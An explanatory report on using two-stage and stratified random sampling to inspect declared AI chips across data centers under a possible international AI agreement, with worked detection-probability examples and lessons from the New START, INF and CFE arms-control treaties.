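# Two-stage and stratified sampling for inspecting AI data centers and their chips

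## What a two-stage inspection is and why it is used

Two-stage sampling is a way to check a large number of items spread across many places. Inspectors first select some of the places, then select some of the items in each selected place, and examine only those items. Census offices and pollsters have long worked this way, selecting districts first and then households. A related method, stratified sampling, sorts the places or items into groups before the selection and takes a set number from each group. Under an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI), the places would be data centers and the items would be the specialized chips inside them. Inspectors would want to know whether a state holds the chips it has declared, in the buildings where it has declared them.

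### Chips, data centers and declarations

An AI chip is a processor built for the large volume of arithmetic needed to train and run large AI models. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early and detailed proposal for chip inspections, distinguished these chips from others by how fast they can exchange data. Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip, can exchange 900 gigabytes a second with other chips, compared with 64 for Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card. Large training runs split one model over hundreds or thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so gaming cards are a poor substitute for data-center chips.

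A data center is a building, or several on one site, where an operator keeps such chips in racks of servers, with the power and cooling they need. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses a figure of about 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100-class chips.

Each state in an agreement would submit a declaration listing its AI facilities and the chips in each, with serial numbers. Shavit notes that makers often burn the serial number into the chip, so an inspector can read it electronically as well as on the hardware. The inspectorate, which is either an international body or one sent by another state, can then check one chip at a time whether each is in the building the inspected state declared.

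No agreement known to be in force in late November 2026 provides for inspections of this kind. In September, the United States and China agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Donald Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI after meeting Xi Jinping in November, but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) could give no details of their content or timing. The US Treasury Secretary also described an understanding that humans must take part in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains it. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The Alva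 Myrdal Centre (2026), an arms-control research group at Uppsala University, also describes a multilateral AI treaty as something in the future.

The closest current practice to a two-stage inspection of AI chips is in export control. The US Bureau of Industry and Security requires certain approved data-center operators to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that inspectors visit data centers holding restricted chips and check the serial numbers of a random sample against those reported.

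### Why a sample is enough

In a hypothetical example, a state declares a million chips in 100 facilities, and five of those facilities hold half of the chips.

| Facilities of the invented state | Number | Chips in each | Chips in total | Share of all chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 5 | 100,000 | 500,000 | 50% |
| Large | 15 | 20,000 | 300,000 | 30% |
| Medium | 40 | 4,000 | 160,000 | 16% |
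| Small | 40 | 1,000 | 40,000 | 4% |
| All | 100 | | 1,000,000 | 100% |

The inspectorate may make ten visits a year to this invented state and has time to check 100 chips on each.

Checking every chip would take too many inspectors. Shavit supposes that one inspector can verify at least 1,000 chips a year, and at that rate the hypothetical state alone would need 1,000 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities across the world, had 280 in 2021. Inspectors would also have to enter every building, which states dislike partly because of the risk of spying. *Proving the Negative*, an article in War on the Rocks, cites the nuclear test-ban talks to show that inspections provide both assurance and opportunities for espionage.

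A random sample gets most of the assurance for very little of the work. Suppose a share d of the declared chips is missing. One check of a randomly drawn chip finds it present with probability 1 − d. If the inspectorate makes n such checks, all of them find their chip present with probability (1 − d)^n. The detection probability, meaning the chance that the sample contains at least one missing chip, is what remains:

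detection probability = 1 − (1 − d)^n

If 1% of the chips are missing, 299 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. The inspectorate needs only 59 checks if 5% are missing, but 2,995 if 0.1% are. The formula does not include the size of the state's stock, so 299 checks are enough for 100,000 chips or ten million, as long as 1% are missing. This makes sampling especially useful for large inventories. The result holds only if every declared chip has the same chance of selection, the inspected state does not learn the selection early enough to fill the gaps, and inspectors notice empty slots.

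The formula also assumes that each check is drawn from the whole stock, so the same chip could be picked twice. Inspectors do not check a chip twice, and each chip they find present slightly raises the share of missing chips among the rest. The exact hypergeometric calculation accounts for this. If M of N chips are missing, the probability that a random sample of n chips includes at least one missing chip is 1 − C(N − M, n) / C(N, n), where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n chips out of N.

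For a sample drawn from a million chips, the two formulas give almost the same result. They diverge once the sample exceeds about a twentieth of the chips it is drawn from, which happens quickly inside a single building. In one of the invented state's small facilities, with ten of its 1,000 chips missing, 95% detection takes 258 checks under the exact formula and 299 under the simple one. The simple formula is more cautious, so an inspectorate that uses it by mistake does some unnecessary work but does not overstate its chance of detection.

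### Shavit's proposal of 2023

Shavit applied this logic to detecting a large training run that broke agreed rules, which is harder than detecting a missing chip. The proposal depends on firmware that saves, at random moments, a fingerprint of the part of the model in the chip's memory. Inspectors would draw chips at random from a directory of all chips and their owners. For each chip, they would confirm the serial number, read the stored fingerprints, and look for physical tampering. The owner would then have to match every fingerprint to the record of a permitted run. One incriminating chip is enough to expose a violation, so the sample only has to be large enough to include one of the chips used in the run.

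The required number of checks in each monitoring period is:

s ≥ [ log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H / (a × T × C)) × (1 − e^(−f × Tm))) ] × (Tm / T)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| s | Chips checked in each monitoring period | about 6,300 |
| p | Desired probability of catching the run | 0.9 |
| H | Size of the training run, in arithmetic operations | 9.9 × 10^24 |
| a | Operations that one chip performs in a day | 8.64 × 10^19 (an H100) |
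| T | Length of the run, in days | 365 |
| C | Chips in the stock under inspection | 10 million |
| f | Fingerprints that a chip saves per day, on average | 0.1 |
| Tm | Length of a monitoring period, in days | 30 |

The example follows the row of Shavit's table for a projected language model of 280 billion parameters and uses the same detection formula as before. A year-long run of this size occupies 314 H100s, or about 0.003% of a stock of ten million chips. About 95% of the chips involved would save a fingerprint within 30 days. Because the run's share of the stock is so small, a 90% chance of detection takes about 77,200 checks a year. An owner of 100,000 chips would face 771 of these checks, and an owner of 1,000 chips would face seven. A cheat gains little by using fewer chips for longer, because the run then goes through more rounds of sampling. Shavit puts the improvement in the odds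 of evasion below 5%. If H is the legal limit, the guarantee covers only runs of at least twice that size, because fingerprints saved before a run reaches the limit are not evidence of a violation.

To estimate the cost of a worldwide system, Shavit assumed ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. The forbidden run would then need only a third as many chips as it would with H100s, so the number of checks triples, to roughly 232,000 a year. At 1,000 checks a year per inspector, that takes about 232 inspectors, somewhat fewer than the IAEA had. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a more recent count, by the research group Epoch AI, of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. On Shavit's other assumptions, that would double the staff to about 470, which is still a size that states have paid for before.

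### What later proposals kept and changed

Most of the later literature still includes physical inspection. Of the eight proposals from 2024 and 2025 that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include on-site inspectors, seven include a registry of chip locations, and six include challenge inspections, which are on-demand visits to suspicious sites. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) uses the US-Russian New START treaty as a model because the treaty allowed each side a limited number of highly structured visits to count specific hardware.

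The inspectors' job has changed. Few of these papers would have inspectors read the history of a training run from randomly drawn chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that inspectors count the chips in a data center and install cameras, so that declared chips stay where they are. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further and puts declared chip facilities under continuous on-site verification. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) relies on six overlapping sources of evidence, including security features in the chips, taps on the network between them, and whistleblowers. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) proposes installing purpose-built verification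 hardware in data centers and processing its results in another data center that both sides have vetted.

Continuous monitoring is clearly stronger than occasional visits if the state accepts it and the equipment works. But much of the equipment does not exist yet, as Baker and colleagues acknowledge, whereas Scher and Thiergart judge that physical inspections could begin immediately. Harack and colleagues also assume that developers will be able to spread training over many distant data centers with little loss of efficiency, so rules must cover small facilities as well as large ones. A permanent presence is easy to imagine at the invented state's five very large sites but hard to justify at its 40 small ones, which together hold 4% of the chips. Sampled visits seem the better choice for those small sites.

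### From random chips to random buildings

Shavit's design has one stage, in which the inspectorate draws chips directly from a directory, regardless of location. In theory this is the most efficient sample possible, but it involves wasteful travel. Suppose the inspectorate aims only to catch a 5% shortfall in the invented state and draws 60 serial numbers at random, one more than the minimum. On average, those 60 chips would be in about 26 of the 100 facilities: all five very large ones, ten or eleven of the large, eight or nine of the medium and two or three of the small. Outside the very large sites, most visits would be to check only one or two chips. At ten visits a year, the inspectorate would need more than two and a half years to see all 60. Catching a 1% shortfall would require 299 chips, which would be in about 58 facilities.

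Shavit saw the difficulty, remarking that a visit may be cost-effective when a facility holds several of the selected chips. The alternative in the paper is to ship the servers to a neutral inspection site. That spares the inspectors the journey, and the figure of 1,000 chips per inspector leans on it, but operators in 26 facilities would still have to pull machines out of service. On-site inspections are labor-intensive and costly enough that IAPS's summary of *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends them for high-risk exports only. (IAPS is the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organization.)

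In two-stage selection, the inspectorate first draws facilities from the facility list, the complete list of declared sites, and then draws chips at random from the inventory of each selected facility. In the invented state, inspectors make ten visits a year and check 100 chips at each, for 1,000 checks in total. A one-stage draw of 1,000 chips would send them to about 85 facilities.

In return for this saving, the inspectorate learns less from 1,000 checks in ten buildings than from 1,000 scattered across the state, because chips in one building tend to be present or missing together. For the same reason, it cannot simply put n = 1,000 into the detection formula to get a result for the whole state. The formula still holds within each building the inspectorate visits. The state-wide result depends heavily on how the inspectorate draws the buildings, and it may well give a site of 100,000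 chips a higher chance of being selected than a site of 1,000.

### Missing chips and undeclared chips

A sample drawn from a state's declaration can only contain chips the state has declared. If a declared chip has left its rack, its serial number is still on the list, so the inspectorate can select it, and the state must then produce it or explain its absence. If the state can do neither, the inspectorate has found an unaccounted chip. A chip the state never declared is not on the list, so no sample can include it, however large or well drawn. If the hypothetical state kept another 50,000 chips at a secret site, the inspectorate could check all one million declared chips, find every one in place, and learn nothing about the secret site.

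Random checks of declared facilities can expose hidden chips only if those chips were taken from the declared inventory. If the invented state moves 10,000 declared chips to a secret hall, 1% of its inventory will be missing, and 299 random checks would detect the gap with 95% probability. These checks would help where satellite surveillance may not. The hall would draw about 10 megawatts, and satellite surveillance might fail below that level, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. If the state instead buys the 10,000 chips covertly or omits them from its first declaration, no declared chips will be missing, so the checks won't detect the hidden ones.

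Nobody knows how many chips could go undetected this way. Of the 20.2 million in Epoch AI's count, researchers traced 15.7 million to an owning company. The facilities they identified house only 15% of the total, though they searched only for large, visible ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as dangerous training needs fewer chips, detecting hidden capacity will be the first part of verification to become unworkable. To address this, Shavit, and later Scher and Thiergart, propose tracking chips from the few factories that can make them to their final owners. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) divides the work much as nuclear arms control does, with accounts and inspections at declared data centers, and challenge inspections, surveillance by national means such as satellites, and human sources everywhere else.

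## Listing the facilities and deciding what counts as one

Before drawing a sample, the inspectorate needs a list of facilities, which statisticians call the sampling frame. Every declared chip must belong to exactly one entry, because inspectors can never select a chip that belongs to none, and a chip that two companies have declared gets two chances of selection. The list must also define where one facility ends and the next begins. Under some sampling methods, a state that chooses those boundaries can cut the visits to a large site almost fivefold.

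### What the list must contain

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls for a register that could serve as a facility list. Each state would submit its register within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force and update it at least every 90 days. The register would include most of the information needed to draw a sample, but it leaves out two items.

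| Item | Why the inspectorate needs it | In MIRI's register? |
|---|---|---|
| Location | To plan the visit and tell whether a chip is where it should be | Yes |
| Operator | To know who must grant access and who keeps the inventory | No |
| Chip types and counts | To work out how large the facility is | Yes |
| Serial numbers | To draw individual chips and spot any that appear twice | Yes, where available |
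| Date of last change | To tell a recent, innocent move from a long-standing gap | No |

The register also asks for the interconnects, the network links between the chips, which help to show which machines work together.

The date of last change matters because a list quickly goes out of date. Suppose the invented state legitimately moves 2% of its million chips between facilities each quarter. By the end of a quarter, the register would have the wrong address for 20,000 chips. A 1% shortfall would be only 10,000 missing chips, so an inspectorate looking for one would mostly find paperwork errors.

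The draft's rule on transfers would fix most of this. A state must give at least 14 days' notice before it moves AI chips, within the country or abroad, and must wait for approval from the treaty's technical body. If the inspectorate adds each completed transfer to the latest register, it will have a current list on the day of the draw.

The register would cover only clusters with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Smaller sets could stay where they are, provided their owners do not link them into larger ones or rotate them between sites to avoid monitoring.

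For larger clusters, the draft also bars states from spreading their chips over so many places that monitoring becomes infeasible, and requires them to move the chips into fewer facilities if the technical body asks. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. Under an appendix, data centers above 10,000 H100-equivalents would stay in place, and clusters below 1,000 would move into shared, monitored buildings.

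Sampling is easier when chips are consolidated into fewer facilities. The invented state's 40 small sites, with 1,000 chips each, are at the appendix's lower limit. If the state moved those chips into its five very large sites, the list would shrink from 100 facilities to 60, and ten visits a year would reach a sixth of them instead of a tenth.

The timetable is less convincing. The treaty text allows 120 days to locate and consolidate all covered clusters, but the appendix allows two years to find those between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents. The inspectorate's first list would therefore omit some small clusters. It would omit few chips, though, since most AI chips are in relatively few large facilities.

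States may object to disclosing where their data centers are, but Baker argues in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that they have already accepted disclosures at least as sensitive. Nearly all states have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Baker's appendix on chip accounts, a hypothetical scheme he does not propose as policy, distinguishes three kinds of cheating: getting chips to undeclared locations, hosting them there, and tampering with chips at known locations. An inspectorate needs a list of the declared locations to tell these apart.

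### How boundaries change the odds

MIRI's draft defines a covered cluster but not a facility. A covered cluster is a set of chips above the 16-H100 limit that are in the same place, share fast network links (more than 25 gigabits a second between servers), or work together over a network. This definition determines what a state must declare, but not where one cluster ends and another begins. One of the draft's examples is Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack-sized machine with 72 chips. A state with 100,000 of these chips on one campus could arguably declare one cluster, or nearly 1,400 if it counted each machine separately.

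The effect on the sample depends on how the inspectorate draws. It could give every facility the same chance. Or it could use selection proportional to size, in which a facility's chance rises with the number of chips it declares:

selection chance = visits per year × chips in the facility / chips in the state

One of the invented state's very large sites might be a campus of five buildings with 20,000 chips each. The state could list it as one facility or as five, and listing it as five would lengthen the list from 100 entries to 104. As before, inspectors make ten visits a year and check 100 chips on each visit.

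| How the inspectorate draws | How the state lists the campus | Chance for each entry | Expected visits to the campus per year | Chance that inspectors check a given chip there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same chance for every entry | One campus | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Same chance for every entry | Five buildings | 0.096 | 0.48 | 1 in 2,080 |
| In proportion to size | One campus | 1 | 1 | 1 in 1,000 |
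| In proportion to size | Five buildings | 0.2 | 1 | 1 in 1,000 |

If every listed facility has an equal chance of being inspected, the state gains by merging entries. Listing the campus as a single facility cuts its expected visits from about one every two years to one every ten. The state can also split sites that it doesn't mind showing. If it declared each of its 40 small sites as five halls of 200 chips, the list would grow to 260 entries, and nearly eight of the ten visits would go to sites that hold 4% of the chips. The draft treaty prohibits splitting only where the purpose is to escape the rules on covered clusters, and it has no rule on merging entries on paper.

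Selection by size removes both incentives. If a facility has k of the N chips and the inspectorate makes v visits, the expected number of visits to that facility is v × k / N, which is v / N per chip whatever the facility's size. In the invented state, every 100,000 chips receive an average of one visit a year, whether they are listed as one entry or fifty.

This stops working when the formula gives a facility a chance above 1. If the state listed two of its 100,000-chip campuses as one facility, the formula would give a chance of 2. The inspectorate would visit the combined facility once and check 100 of its 200,000 chips, which would halve each chip's chance of being checked. To avoid this, the inspectorate could count the facility as two visits and check 200 chips there, or cap the size of an entry at the state's total number of chips divided by the number of visits, which is 100,000 chips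 here.

The detection probability can differ even when the expected number of visits is the same. Suppose 1,000 chips are missing from one building on the campus. If the campus is a single facility, inspectors visit every year and draw their 100 chips from all five buildings. With 1% of the campus's chips missing, they have a 63% chance of finding that at least one chip in their sample is gone. If each building is a separate facility, inspectors visit the affected building only one year in five. They would almost certainly detect the loss on that visit, because 5% of the building's chips are missing, but the overall chance of detection in any year is about 20%.

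The difference is smaller if the missing chips are spread evenly over the buildings. Listing the campus as one facility still gives 63%, while listing the buildings separately and drawing them independently gives 49%, because independent draws would miss all five buildings in about one year in three. Always selecting exactly one of the five would also give 63%.

Larger units therefore seem better for detection, up to the size cap, but they require the state to let inspectors into all five buildings to check about 20 chips in each.

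### Campuses and cloud regions

The other argument for treating a campus as one facility is that chips move easily inside it. If the operator has lent chips from one building to another for work it wants to hide, staff can return them soon after learning which building the inspectors have chosen. Taking chips off the campus means loading them onto trucks and passing a gate, which is slower and easier to see. Listing the campus as one site also avoids discrepancies from innocent moves, such as a technician installing a server in the building next door.

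A state might still prefer to list buildings separately, for instance because one serves its armed forces and it wants to negotiate access to that one on its own. It seems best to list the campus as one facility and record the building next to each chip's serial number. Inspectors would also need a site plan that shows the perimeter. Nuclear arms control has precedents for this. MIRI's draft notes that the START I treaty came with an agreement to exchange site diagrams, and *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* reports that international nuclear inspectors verify the layout of facilities and, under some agreements, visit non-nuclear buildings next to them.

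A cloud region is harder to classify. It is a group of data centers, often spread around a metropolitan area, that a cloud company sells to customers as one location. The company may keep one inventory for the whole region and run it as one system, which is a reason to treat the region as one unit. The network test in MIRI's draft also supports this, because data centers in a region usually have links much faster than 25 gigabits a second.

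The individual site is the better unit for counting chips because, although work can move between sites in the same region in moments, chips have to go by road. Each site also has its own gate and guards, and inspectors who had to check 100 chips across six sites would spend much of the day driving. The list can record which sites belong to the same region, so that the inspectorate knows where an operator could most easily borrow replacement chips.

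### How the US export rule counts linked data centers

A US export rule published on November 19, 2026 instead adds up computing power across connected sites. Suppliers need a license for advanced chips if they know the chips are going to a data center that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies that are based, or have an ultimate parent based, in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "aggregate TPP", the sum of the chips' total processing performance (an official measure of speed). The Vanguard USA (2026) reported a TechCrunch estimate that this equals the maximum output of about 750 Nvidia H100s.

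The limit applies to one data center or to several "linked" ones. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) describes linked data centers as facilities whose physical or digital network connections let them operate together by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips And Data Centers* (2026) joins these activities with "or" instead of "and". The difference could matter because two sites that only keep backup copies of each other's data would count as linked under Katten's wording, but probably not under Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) mentions only the sharing of computing resources or workloads.

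Suppose a Chinese company rents 400 H100s at each of two sites. Each site gives it about 6.3 million units of computing power, well under the limit. If the sites are linked, the total is 12.7 million and the license requirement applies. If two different Chinese companies rent 400 chips each, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds that the rule does not settle whether to combine them. Katten advises operators to track computing power for each group of related customers across linked sites.

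An operator could get around a limit of this kind by splitting its operations across sites, staying below the limit at each one while providing far more in total. Adding up linked sites prevents this. But if every entry on the list has the same chance of being drawn, adding up linked sites would help the inspected state, because it would turn many small entries into a few large ones.

The rule also counts it as a transfer when a data center starts renting its chips to a restricted customer above the limit, even though the chips stay in their racks. An inspectorate that only checks whether chips are present can ignore changes of customer, but it needs to know about every physical move.

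### Shared halls

In a shared hall, one company owns the building and several others keep their own servers there, often in locked cages. Responsibility can be divided further. A US rule issued in January 2025 and now rescinded recognized that different parties may own the data center, guard it, own the chips, protect the software and use the computing power, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025).

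The owner of the hall may know little about what is inside. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* (2025) that companies that only host their tenants' servers may have assumed that export controls hardly concerned them. It advises them to find out which chips they host, who owns them and who has access. Inspectors may therefore need the owner to let them into the building and the tenant to unlock the cage and provide the serial numbers.

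The inspectorate could use the hall, the cage or the operator as its sampling unit. If it samples operators, one company answers for all its chips, but inspecting a company that rents space in ten halls takes ten trips. If it samples cages, inspectors leave the other tenants undisturbed, but tenants can lend each other chips across the aisle. The hall is probably the best unit, with the operator recorded for each serial number and both landlord and tenants required to admit inspectors.

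Shared halls would become more common under MIRI's draft, because owners of small clusters would keep ownership of their chips but house them in a larger facility and use them remotely. Shared halls make double counting likely. If the landlord and a tenant both declared the same 4,000 chips, those chips would have about an 8% chance of a visit instead of 4% if facilities were selected by size. The inspectorate can prevent this by comparing serial numbers across the whole list before it draws the sample.

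### Spares, stored chips and chips in transit

Operators keep spare chips to replace those that fail, and one pool of spares may serve many data centers. If the pool has no fixed place on the list, an operator can explain any missing chip by saying it is in the pool or away for repair. Each spare should therefore be listed, like any other chip, under the building where it is.

If a separate warehouse for spares held 500 of the invented state's million chips, selection by size would give it a 0.005 chance of a visit each year, or one visit in 200 years on average. The inspectorate could instead combine it with the nearest data center and cover both in one trip, but only if the two are close enough for inspectors to watch both at once.

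Under MIRI's draft, broken chips count as working chips until the technical body has certified their destruction, so an operator cannot remove a chip from the list by calling it defective. Read literally, the transfer rule would make an operator wait at least 14 days to bring in a replacement for a repair, even from across town, because the emergency exception covers only safety and security. Operators could avoid the delay by keeping spares at each data center. This would also suit the inspectorate, because replacements would then stay inside one facility.

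Stored chips need an entry even if nobody has plugged them in, and the natural unit for that entry is the warehouse. The chips use no power and give off no heat, so surveillance based on power or heat will not find them. The draft's definition of a cluster would include them, since it only requires chips above the limit to be in the same place.

Chips in transit aren't in a building that inspectors can visit. They could be listed under the sender, the receiver or the shipment itself. Treating a shipment as a facility makes little sense, because it may arrive before the inspectors do. The draft gives inspectors the opportunity to observe transfers and, for international ones, requires both states to coordinate the route, custody and receipt with the technical body. It doesn't specify whose inventory the chips belong to during transit.

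The simplest rule would keep chips in transit on the sender's entry until the receiver confirms their arrival. If the inspectorate draws one of these chips, the sender shows the approved transfer and inspectors check the chip at its destination. Without such a rule, a state that always had a few thousand chips in transit could keep them out of every draw.

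## How many visits an agreement allows

An inspection quota is the largest number of inspections that an agreement allows in a period, such as the ten visits a year in the invented state. A statistician would calculate the quota from a goal, such as a given chance of visiting at least one facility with missing chips. If ten of the 100 facilities had chips missing and all 100 were equally likely to be selected, ten visits would give a 67% chance of reaching at least one of those ten, and a 95% chance would take 25 visits. In arms control, negotiators have usually bargained over the number instead, and inspectors have done what they could with the result.

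Calculation has played some part in setting quotas. *Quotas for CFE Treaty declared site inspections for baseline validation* is cataloged under 2008 but treats the 1990 treaty as still to come. It used decision analysis to recommend a quota to one side, but the other side still had to accept the number. None of the three treaties below ties its quota to a chance of detection.

### New START: a fixed number

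New START, which limited the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia, entered into force on February 5, 2011, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Treaty text* (2010). Each side could make 18 inspections a year, including ten "Type One" inspections at bases with deployed missiles or bombers and eight "Type Two" inspections of non-deployed systems.

The earlier START I treaty had allowed 28 visits. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains that Russia had fewer facilities left to inspect, and that each Type One visit combined two older kinds of inspection, one to check the declared data and one to count warheads. If the ten Type One visits count double, New START's total is also 28.

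The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a US advocacy group, uses this equivalence to defend the lower number. It also notes that the 18 visits had to cover only 35 Russian sites, whereas START I's 28 had to cover 70 sites in four countries. That is 0.51 visits per site each year, 29% more than START I's 0.40. The group quotes Admiral Mike Mullen, then the top US military officer, as saying there were "almost twice as many inspections per facility", which is true only if each Type One visit counts as two.

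A Type One visit to a missile base was a two-stage sample, with bases as the first stage and missiles as the second:

1. The inspecting side announced that a team was coming, and named the base after the team had arrived in the country.
2. At the base, the hosts told the team how many deployed missiles were there and how many warheads each one carried.
3. The team picked one missile.
4. The hosts opened the front of that missile. They could put covers over the warheads to hide their design, but the team had to be able to count them and compare the total with the hosts' figure.

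The hosts had to give a figure for every missile before they knew which one the team would pick, so any false figure could have been the one the team checked. An AI agreement could copy this order by having the operator confirm the serial numbers in a building before the inspectorate selects any.

Each missile and bomber also had a unique identifier, a number that its owner assigned and included in notifications to the other side. Inspectors could read the number on the missile itself, which made it harder to show the same missile at two bases or to substitute a compliant missile for the one they had picked. Serial numbers would do the same for chips.

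Ten missiles a year is a small sample. If a side had 500 deployed missiles and understated the warheads on 25 of them, ten random picks would have about a 40% chance of including at least one of the 25. But inspectors did not have to pick at random, and both governments could also check with satellites and other intelligence.

New START had a ten-year term, with an option to extend it by up to five years. The two governments used the full extension in 2021, so the treaty and its right to 18 visits expired in February 2026. The quota had gone unused for nearly six years by then, because the pandemic interrupted visits in March 2020 and they never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

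### The INF Treaty: a falling schedule

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. Under Article XI of the *INF Treaty Text* (1987), each side could make 20 inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five, and 10 a year for the last five. That adds up to 185 over 13 years.

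The two sides had three years to destroy all their missiles of these types. After that, every site should have been empty, and inspectors only had to confirm that no missiles had returned. This probably explains why the quota fell. If an AI agreement allowed states to keep their chips, there would be no such reason to reduce visits over time.

The yearly quota did not cover every kind of inspection. Between 30 and 90 days after the treaty took effect, each side could also inspect almost all of the other's declared sites to check the first declaration. Inspections of missile destruction and permanent monitoring at the gates of one factory on each side did not count toward the quota either. If an AI agreement also kept checks of the first declaration outside the quota, the inspectorate would start with a list it had reason to trust.

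For visits under the quota, the inspecting side named the site between 4 and 24 hours after its team landed. The hosts then had nine hours to get the team there.

Soviet inspectors could also visit US missile bases in allied countries, but neither side could use more than half of its yearly visits in any one of these countries. According to a paper of the Belgian Chamber of Representatives, nobody could estimate how many inspections would take place in Belgium, because the quota covered all the countries together. This uncertainty is useful to an inspectorate. If five states each had their own quota of two visits, each would know after its second visit that no more were coming that year, whereas states sharing a quota of ten could not be sure until all ten had been used.

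An INF inspection team of up to ten people had 24 hours, or 32 if the hosts agreed, to search the whole site, including any structure or container big enough to hold a missile. There was no second stage of sampling. Ten people cannot check 100,000 chips in a day, so an AI agreement would have to provide for sampling inside the building. Its limits on team size and hours would then cap the number of chips inspectors could check, in addition to the quota on visits.

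### The CFE Treaty: a percentage

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), signed in 1990, limited the tanks, armored vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters of NATO and Warsaw Pact countries. Its *Protocol on Inspection* set each state's inspection quota as a percentage of that state's "objects of verification". These were usually brigades, regiments, air wings or other military units that held these weapons, but they could also be storage sites, repair units or airfields.

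| Period | Quota | Inspections of a state with 100 objects |
|---|---|---|
| First 120 days | 20% | 20 |
| Each of the next three years, while states reduced their weapons | 10% | 10 |
| The following 120 days | 20% | 20 |
| Every year after that | 15% | 15 |

The quota was highest at the start and after the reductions, when there were new declarations to check. Twenty inspections in 120 days is a rate of about 61 a year. States with very few objects had to accept at least one inspection a year.

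Several objects often shared one site, as when two regiments had the same base. Inspectors chose the site first, between one and 16 hours after they arrived in the country. There, the hosts gave them a diagram showing which areas belonged to each unit, and the inspectors had half an hour to choose a unit. They could then enter that unit's areas and the base's common areas, but not areas that belonged only to another unit. Each unit they inspected counted as one inspection, so inspecting all three regiments at a base counted as three.

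Under this rule, a campus of five data centers could count as one site with five objects, and inspecting all of it would take five of the ten visits. If the agreement treated the campus as one facility, inspecting it would take one visit. The CFE rule did make the extra inspections easier to carry out. Inspectors could start on a second unit at the same site within three hours of naming it. A team could stay in the country for 48 hours for its first inspection and 36 more for each further one, up to ten days, which is enough for six inspections on one trip.

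The protocol also allowed challenge inspections, in which inspectors could search an area of up to 65 square kilometers outside the declared sites. In the treaty's final phase, these could make up as much as 23% of a state's inspections, or three out of 15. Each one counted against the quota for declared sites, so investigating a suspicion left one fewer routine inspection.

### Why states wanted a limit

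Cost was one reason arms control treaties limited the number of inspections. According to the State Department's analysis of New START, printed in the U.S. Senate's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction* (2010), the two presidents wanted a simpler and less costly version of START I's verification. Inspections also cost the inspected state money. Under the CFE protocol, it had to provide inspectors with food, lodging, work space, transport and medical care. A data center operator would also have to spare staff to escort inspectors and might have to interrupt customers' work.

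States also limited visits because they feared spying. CFE hosts could cover sensitive equipment and keep inspectors out of sensitive places, and the limit on visits reduced the remaining risk.

The third reason was reciprocity, since each government had to accept the same rules it imposed on the other. In INF and New START, the two sides had equal numbers of visits, but equal numbers can give very uneven coverage. If the invented state and a rival with 25 facilities each agreed to host ten visits a year, inspectors would reach 10% of the invented state's facilities and 40% of the rival's. Setting visits as a percentage of facilities would give both states the same coverage, but the state with more facilities would have to host more visits.

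The CFE protocol also had to divide visits among many inspecting states. No state could use more than half of another's quota in a calendar year, and each of the two groups of countries decided how to share inspections among its members. A single international inspectorate would not have this problem.

### When the number of facilities grows

If the invented state grows from 100 facilities to 200, ten visits a year will cover 5% of them instead of 10%. A 10% quota would rise to 20 visits, keeping coverage the same. In the table, ten facilities have missing chips, every facility has the same chance of a visit, and inspectors always find the problem when they visit one of the ten.

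| Facilities | Coverage with ten visits | Chance of detection with ten visits | Visits under a 10% quota | Chance of detection under a 10% quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 67% | 10 | 67% |
| 200 | 5% | 41% | 20 | 66% |
| 400 | 2.5% | 23% | 40 | 66% |

A percentage seems the better choice for a growing industry, because a dangerous training run depends on how many chips a state has diverted, not on their share of its stock. A state that needs 10,000 hidden chips still needs 10,000 after its industry doubles. A fixed number of visits works better if cheating grows with the industry. With 20 bad facilities among 200, ten visits would still have a 66% chance of reaching at least one.

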